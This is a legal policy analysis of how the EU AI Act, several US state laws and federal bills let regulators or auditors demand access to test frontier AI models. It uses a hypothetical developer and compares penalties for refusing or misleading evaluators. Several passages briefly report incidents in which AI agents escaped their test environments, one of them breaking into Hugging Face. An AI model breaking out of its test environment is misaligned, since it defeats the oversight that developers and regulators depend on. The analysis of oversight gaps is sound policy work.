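The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement. Larkfield may send reasoned objections to a particular expert but can't veto one, so it has much less control than a developer that hires its own auditor. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, or if the expert's security lapses.

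### The fine for refusing access

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure that the Commission requests under Article 93, such as withdrawing a model from the market
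- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

The last item is effectively a refusal offence, but the Commission must show at least negligence, as it must under EU competition law when a company breaks a seal. Larkfield would probably be negligent if an engineer forgot to lift the cap on queries, but probably not if a fire destroyed the only servers able to run the model. The fault requirement therefore serves part of the purpose of the "reasonable excuse" defence in British drink-driving law, although the Act provides no defence by that name.

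The maximum fine for all four is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of the infringement's nature, gravity and duration.

Article 101 contains one ceiling on fines, as it did when the Act passed in 2024. Some published accounts give a lower maximum for denying access or ignoring an information request, which a later amendment does not explain. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, wrongly puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would then be €100 million instead of €300 million.

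The mistake probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers AI systems (products such as a recruitment tool), not the models they are built on. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the penalty as 1% or €7.5 million for misleading a national authority or a certification body about an AI system, and 3% or €15 million for ignoring an information request about a general-purpose model or obstructing its evaluation.

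Under the lower figure, a developer hiding a breach could have refused the Commission access to its model and faced a maximum fine only a third as large as the one for the breach itself.

### Daily penalties

The Act lets the Commission fine a developer for a refusal, but not impose periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of refusal, like Ofcom's daily penalty for 4chan. The sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines, and Articles 91 and 92 don't provide for daily payments either. Article 101 does mention periodic penalty payments when it lists what the Commission should consider in fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Implementing Regulation mentions them several times in its rules on time limits. However, an implementing regulation can only add detail to the Act, not create a new penalty. The references look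 like leftovers from another law or an earlier draft.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added *Article 75c* to the Act in July 2026. The article lets the AI Office impose daily payments to make a company submit to an investigation or an inspection, or answer a formal demand for information. It covers only operators under Article 75(1), which are mainly companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model and companies whose AI systems form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

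| Provision | What it covers | Conduct | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 101 | General-purpose models | Refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring or misanswering an information request, and other breaches | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Article 99(5) | AI systems | Giving misleading information to an authority or certification body | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Article 75c | AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself | Refusing an investigation or inspection, among other things | Daily payments of up to 5%, apparently of average daily turnover |

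ChatGPT is an AI system that OpenAI builds on its own models. The AI Office could therefore threaten OpenAI with daily penalty payments for refusing an inspection about ChatGPT, but apparently not for refusing to let the Commission evaluate the underlying model under Article 92. The Office might try to examine the model by investigating ChatGPT, but a developer would probably contest that.

For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum daily payment would be about €1.4 million, and the total would pass the €300 million ceiling of Article 101 after 219 days. Without daily payments, if a developer pays its fine and still refuses, the Commission's best option is presumably to make a new request and fine it again.

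The same division applies to on-site inspections. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists them among the AI Office's new powers, and Mondaq places them, along with interviews, under Article 75a, which again concerns AI systems. An official who wants to see how Larkfield trained its model would have to rely on Larkfield for access.

### From a refusal to a fine

After the deadline passes, the Commission must send Larkfield its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Larkfield then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also see the Commission's file. If the file contains another company's business secrets, normally only named outside lawyers and experts who have agreed to strict terms may read the full version. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

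The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If a refusal continues, the five years start only when it ends. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to an outer limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. Once a decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine. Developers replace their models within months, so although the Commission could still fine Larkfield in 2028 for blocking an evaluation in 2026, the evaluation itself would by then be mostly of historical interest.

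In urgent cases, the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one that holds at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act. Refusing access would arguably be enough for that finding, because Article 92 says that the provider "shall" give it, but the Commission would still need separate evidence that the model was dangerous. Under American drug law, refusal alone makes the drugs unlawful to sell.

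The legal basis for interim measures may also be weak. The Regulation is based on two paragraphs of the Act, which require the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither paragraph mentions interim measures, so a developer facing one could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted.

The ordinary route to a market restriction is Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that prevents the evaluation makes that request harder to justify, which is a good reason to treat refusal as seriously as a breach of the provider's other duties.

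### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Article 92 protects only the Commission's access, so a developer that refuses to let outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo test its model does not commit the refusal offence. Their access depends on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes one way for providers to meet their duties under the Act.

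Under Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories promise to give independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, which comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed. The Code separately calls for outside evaluators to take part in a model's risk assessment, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

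Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers what an evaluation team needs, including computing power, information and time. It treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues took their minimum from that figure. METR had less time with Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that the Code has not yet made 20 days the normal practice. This does not prove that Anthropic breached the Code, because the figure is a guide and other evaluators may have had longer.

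The Code binds only the companies that signed it. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, and names Meta as the most prominent large developer that did not sign. Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as an offence, so a signatory that shut out every evaluator would risk a fine only if the Commission concluded that it had also failed in its duties under the Act. The Commission must, however, take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

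Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the model misbehave. It doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. The commitment to use outsiders comes from the Code, so Meta could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described the duty more strongly, telling Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

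The Commission's main leverage over companies that haven't signed the Code is extra scrutiny. According to Christoph, under its guidelines these companies can expect more information requests and will have to supply more detail. That gives companies a reason to sign, but a fairly weak one for those with enough lawyers to handle the requests.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before its powers took effect, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill as much as Britain did. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still had no access, although AISI had already tested the model. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had requested access.

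The AI Office started its new role with few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right. One set of requests asked leading developers about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

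Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because the Act's July amendments, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), distinguish simple requests from those the AI Office makes by formal decision. For the AI systems those amendments cover, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for answering it falsely. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply" the information, and failure to comply is punishable under Article 101. On that reading, the August requests were compulsory despite their title.

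Nobody seems to have tested the point. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which agents had escaped from their test environments. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

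Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for any system of written questions, because even a truthful company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The Commission could only find out about such an incident by examining the logs or the model itself.

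In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 4 December, it had announced no request for access under Article 92, no proceedings and no fine.

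Four months is a short time for the Commission, which took about 20 months to fine E.ON over a broken seal. The Commission is also preparing to do more tests itself. It is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. In November the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluators. Its questions include who should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes about the scope of their work, and how long a provider may delay publication. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

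The lack of access requests has at least two possible explanations. The Commission may not need access yet, because companies are answering its questions, or it may not be ready to use it, because its staff is small and its test environments are still being built. The public record is consistent with both explanations. A first demand for a model's weights would help settle the question, particularly if the Commission later said what it did with them.

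### Objections from developers and their lawyers

No large developer appears to have publicly criticized the Commission's power to demand access under Article 92. The sharpest legal dispute so far is about which models the Act covers.

The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that legal experts doubt whether the Act applies to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents broke into the company during an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

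This answer is plausible for the Hugging Face attack, because a test that breaks into another company's servers is no longer purely internal. Bloomberg's sources made a related argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But if the Commission won't apply the rules to a model in testing, as the official's first sentence suggests, it can't use Article 92 to examine a dangerous unreleased model that has stayed in its test environment. AISI and CAISI do examine unreleased models, by agreement. The EU's compulsory power would start at about the point where the public can already use the model, though it would let the Commission examine the model in more depth than the public can.

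The Implementing Regulation gives slight support to a wider view, because an interim measure that prevents a provider from making a model available would make most sense before release. The EU courts will probably have to decide how early in a model's development the Act applies, and a developer that refused access to an unreleased model would give them the opportunity.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected to the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He has a point about external evaluators, given what Article 55 says. The Commission says that the Code is voluntary and that a company may prove its compliance in some other way. That is true, but Meta has to guess which other ways the AI Office will accept.

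Security is a more practical worry. If a developer hands over its weights, or opens the servers that host them, thieves can target the evaluator too. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model, its spokesperson promised only the necessary precautions. The July Regulation requires the Commission to assess outside experts' security before appointing them, but sets no comparable test for the Commission's own systems. Developers could reasonably ask for one before the new test environments open.

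Martino Lena objects on different grounds, arguing that access will achieve less than the Commission hopes. Developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the Act does not make them disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. This would help officials who, even with full access to a model, might otherwise spend weeks working out why the developer had stopped after one test. The taxonomy would complement the access power but could not replace it, because a developer can describe its choices accurately and still be wrong about what its model can do.

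The EU also faces political resistance. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions further. When ECO and other Portuguese outlets asked Virkkunen what would come next, she replied that several American states were investigating too.

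## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: disclosure and hired auditors

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but none appears to give a state body a general right to test models like the one Article 92 gives the European Commission. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an auditor the developer chooses and pays.

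California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains, and apply to any developer whose models are available in the state. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. Congress could override all three.

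### California's published safety plans

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, though the law's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

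The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside evaluators, but a developer that uses none can apparently comply by saying so. If a developer promises evaluators access in its framework, breaking that promise is a violation. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to very little. For example, a developer that promises every evaluator 20 business days with the model risks a penalty if it grants only ten, but it would face almost no risk if it had promised only "appropriate access".

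Before Illinois signed its law, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. An attorney general who suspected a violation could sue and ask the court to order the developer to hand over evidence, perhaps including the model. But the attorney general would first need grounds for suspicion, which would often come from testing the model.

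*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends California's approach in SB 53. Regulating AI early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It lets companies design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check their claims.

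The checking is the weaker part of this arrangement. An official can tell from Larkfield's framework and model reports whether they contradict each other. But if Larkfield's tests missed a dangerous capability, both documents could be honest and consistent, and the official would have no reason to doubt them.

### Two California laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, but developers do not have to use it. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the bill, which he wrote, as the country's first such framework.

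Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set procedures for suspending these organisations, for example over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in their audit reports. But the law does not require any developer to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit (section 8898.4).

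An early version of the law would have given developers a strong incentive to volunteer for audits. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. The change removed most of the reason to seek an audit, but the early version would have been dangerous with a lenient auditor, because a developer could have paid for a certificate and then used it as a defence in court.

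AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI developer needs to comply with California law without registering with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars registered auditors from:

- auditing a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- auditing their own work
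- assigning someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months
- letting staff negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version allows an auditor to start negotiating for a job there the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

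AB 1405 deals with access indirectly, by requiring the auditor's report to describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available. If Larkfield refused to let a registered auditor run its model, the auditor would have to record the refusal or risk removal from the registry. But the auditor gives the report to Larkfield, and AB 1405 does not require Larkfield to publish it or send it to the state.

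### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is much like SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. The law firm adds that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, although Mondaq lists whistleblower protections as a feature of all three laws. Whether the act protects whistleblowers matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that the developer gave an evaluator an older checkpoint. Illinois protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide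 an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

The Illinois statute calls for an audit of compliance with Section 10, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, report on new models and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield's framework promises a weak test and Larkfield carries it out, the auditor can truthfully report that Larkfield complied. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations".

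The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material deviations from Section 10, the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Illinois officials may see no more of developers' reports than the public does. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* states that developers will share full reports with the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. However, the statute requires only a redacted copy, and developers may keep their redactions even when officials ask for access. The Act also exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some of them, but it does not oblige developers to supply them.

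### An auditor with documents but no model

Suppose it is 2028 and Larkfield is now large enough for SB 315 to cover it. In its framework, Larkfield has promised to test every new model for the ability to plan attacks on power grids. It gives its auditor the unredacted framework, the test reports and the minutes of the meeting at which it approved the release, but refuses the auditor's request to run the model.

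Section 10(d)(1) entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act doesn't specify whether a model counts as material. The only example it gives is unredacted versions of published documents, and it lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. Both suggest that the drafters had documents in mind, but the list is expressly not exhaustive.

Even if the duty to give auditors access covers the model itself, the auditor has to need the model for the audit. The auditor can probably use logs and test reports to find out whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised. But suppose Larkfield has also announced that its model cannot plan an attack on a power grid. Section 10(f) forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit also covers compliance with that rule. The auditor could then argue, I think convincingly, that it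 has to run the model to check the announcement. If Larkfield refused, it would probably violate Section 10(d)(1), but perhaps not if it had made no such announcement.

Breaking the duty does not necessarily lead to a penalty. Section 25 lists the violations that do:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a misleading statement that Section 10(f) forbids
- failing to have an independent audit performed "as required by" Section 10(d)
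- failing to report a serious incident
- failing to follow the developer's own framework

Denying the auditor access is not on the list. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. Larkfield would reply that it hired a qualified auditor and has a signed report. The Act does not settle the question, and nobody can test it in court before 2028. If Larkfield's framework had promised the auditor access to the model, the attorney general would have a much easier case under the last item. The auditor cannot sue, because the Act gives private parties no right to enforce it.

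The most likely consequence for Larkfield is embarrassment. If the refusal broke Section 10, it was also a deviation, which the auditor should report if it was material, and Larkfield would have to publish that report, subject to redactions. The auditor could also refuse to sign, which would leave Larkfield without an audit and clearly liable to a penalty until it found another auditor.

Misleading the auditor is riskier than refusing access, so a developer with something to hide is better off refusing. Section 10(f) covers private statements as well as public ones, so Larkfield would commit a violation that Section 25 penalises if it told its auditor that it had run tests it never ran. Supplying an older checkpoint under the new model's name would probably also be a violation if Larkfield used it to support a claim about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in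 good faith would not protect a developer that switched models on purpose.

The same questions have these answers under the other state laws:

| | SB 53 (California) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give access, and to whom? | Nobody, unless the developer's framework promises it | Nobody | No auditor has a right to it | A large developer, to the auditor it hires |
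| Access to what? | Only what the framework promises | Nothing; the auditor records gaps in access | Nothing beyond required disclosures | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| By when? | No deadline for access | Auditors register from 2029 | No deadline for access | Audits every year from 2028; no deadline for access |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Auditor loses its registration | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
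| Is refusing an auditor a breach? | Only if it breaks the framework | No | No separate offence | Yes, if the auditor needed the material, but a penalty is doubtful |
| Is misleading an auditor a breach? | Yes, for materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Not by the developer | Probably, for similar statements | Yes, for materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework |

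A $1 million penalty would be small even if it were certain to be imposed. A developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for a large developer under SB 315, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine for the same company, if it refused to let the Commission evaluate its model, would be at least €15 million. Illinois has a daily penalty of $1,000, but it applies to companies that fail to file a statement of their ownership and contact details or file a false one.

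### Auditors chosen and paid by the developer

SB 315 includes some protection against biased auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's results. But the developer can still pay the fee in full and hire a different auditor the next year.

Suppose Larkfield pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the work for another five years. If a critical report raised the chance of losing Larkfield from 10% to 60%, it would cost the auditor an expected $5 million in fees. SB 315 does not penalize auditors for being too lenient. The market is also very small, so an auditor known for severity could run out of potential clients after alienating two or three.

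The Act doesn't define "financial interest" either. Lawyers could argue about whether the term covers the joint business group of Anthropic and Accenture. California's AB 1405 is clearer on this point because it also covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's SB 315 relies on a profession that doesn't exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards come mainly from financial auditing, and an accountant couldn't use them to judge whether a developer tested its model hard enough.

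Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose ways to build an AI auditing profession and keep it independent. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. They propose standard terms of engagement, to make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

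These measures would reduce the pressure on the auditor, but the developer would still pay for the audit, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Illinois could build on SB 315, which already makes each large developer pay a share of the state's costs of administering the Act. If the legislature let the state collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, no developer could drop an auditor for writing a critical report. The state would need officials able to judge which auditors are competent, and the assignments could become political.

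Cooling-off periods also have a drawback, because few people know how to do this work. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A strict rule might have kept that last person out of the job where the state most needed technical knowledge.

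An auditor's independence also can't make up for limited access. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. An audit in which Larkfield supplied documents but no model would depend heavily on Larkfield's honesty, however independent the auditor was.

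Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and could benefit from a larger audit market. This is a reason to be cautious about their call for more audits, but less of a reason to doubt their proposals for policing auditors, which would make their own work harder.

*Trust but Verify* also asks California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. SB 813 is a start on evaluation because it will at least identify competent assessors, but the state still has to give developers a reason to use them.

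### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

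Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before have control over their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

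The companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to a rival. The worry is reasonable, because someone who spends months inside one developer learns a great deal about how it trains its models. But a reader may need information about training to judge the risk. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks but make evaluators more dependent on a single developer.

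In voluntary evaluations, the contract decides who controls the text of the report. In Illinois audits under SB 315, the auditor writes the report, and the Act gives the developer no right to approve its conclusions. The developer can still remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed information for five years.

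If Larkfield's auditor wrote that it had not been allowed to run the model, Larkfield would struggle to justify redacting that sentence as a trade secret. It would have a stronger case for redacting a paragraph that explained which training method made the auditor want to run the model. The attorney general could challenge that redaction by arguing that the published report did not comply with the Act, but would have no right to see the redacted paragraph first.

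## US federal bills for mandatory testing

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring developers to let outsiders test their models, although members of both parties had been proposing one since 2024. That year five senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney, called for an office in the Department of Commerce to ensure that the riskiest frontier models were evaluated before release. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, compares these evaluations to the government's security reviews of foreign investments.

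Later bills are more specific. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, and Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) followed on 10 November with the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, has described its terms.

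| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Secure AI Development Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Energy Department | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA | Private organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department and hired by the developer |
| Trigger | The department's request, for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Planned release of a model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Planned release of a covered model, or of a substantially modified version | The organisation's request |
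| Material to hand over | Code, training data, weights and anything else the program needs | Weights and the software needed to run the model | Access to the model, plus information on training, safety tests and release plans | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| Time limit | None | Access at least 21 days before release | 30 days for the review, with one 30-day extension | "Timely" access; a report at least every six months |
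| Penalty | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on release | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations; no fine reported | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| If the tester is late | No rule | The developer may release | The developer may release | No effect on release |

### A refusal under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

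The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest of these to making refusal an offence. Section 4, in the copy published as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), requires a developer to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over whatever the program needs on request. Nobody may deploy a model without complying with that duty, and giving the model away counts as deployment. Anyone who breaks either rule "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day".

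Suppose the bill is law and Larkfield has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March the department asks for the weights to test whether the model can plan attacks on power grids. On 15 March Larkfield refuses and offers an API connection instead. It releases the model to customers on 1 April and hands over the weights on 14 May.

Larkfield's best defence is that the department did not need the weights, but Larkfield would probably still lose. The bill covers materials "necessary to carry out the program", which "may include" weights, so a court could decide that an API was enough for this test. However, the program also has to collect data on whether a foreign adversary could turn the model into a weapon. An adversary who stole the weights could train the safeguards out of the model, and the department could not reproduce that through an ordinary API connection.

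The next dispute would be about when the violation began, because the bill sets no deadline for answering a request. If it began with the refusal on 15 March, it lasted 60 days and the minimum fine is $60 million. If it began with the request, the minimum is $74 million. The release on 1 April began a second violation, which lasted 43 days. The bill does not specify whether Larkfield owes another $43 million for those days or a single daily fine for both violations.

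The government would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The bill doesn't mention intent or negligence and allows no defence of reasonable excuse, so a developer that couldn't comply because its servers had burned down would apparently face the same minimum fine as one that was hiding something. The bill also doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. If a court treated it as criminal, it might require proof of a guilty state of mind, which American courts normally presume to be an element of a crime.

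Larkfield would have to pay at least $60 million for withholding the weights, but it could sell the model again once it handed them over on 14 May, even if the department then found that the model could black out a region. The program writes a report on each model for its developer and gathers evidence for Congress, but it cannot stop a release because of a bad result.

Penalizing refusal but not failure fits the bill's stated purpose, which is to give Congress evidence on which to base later rules. A refusal deprives Congress of that evidence whether or not the model is safe. A drunk driver refuses a breath test because failing it brings a ban, but a developer that fails the test under this bill faces no legal penalty. Its main reasons to refuse are therefore bad publicity, the risk of a leak, and fear of what Congress or another agency might do with the result.

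### Gaps in the bill

The bill doesn't say what happens if the department is slow or unprepared. It requires developers to "participate in the program" without defining participation. Depending on the definition, Larkfield could release its model the day after handing over the material, before anyone had tested it, or might have to wait until the department completed the test, however long that took. The department could also demand weights before it had staff able to test them, and the fine for refusing would still accrue. In *Breault*, the Supreme Court of Canada acquitted a driver because the police had demanded a breath test without having a device.

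The bill also sets no minimum size for developers. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, so a ten-person company that fine-tuned a free model could face the same minimum penalty of $1 million a day as OpenAI. Apart from allowing classified tests, the bill has no rules for protecting the weights and trade secrets that developers hand over.

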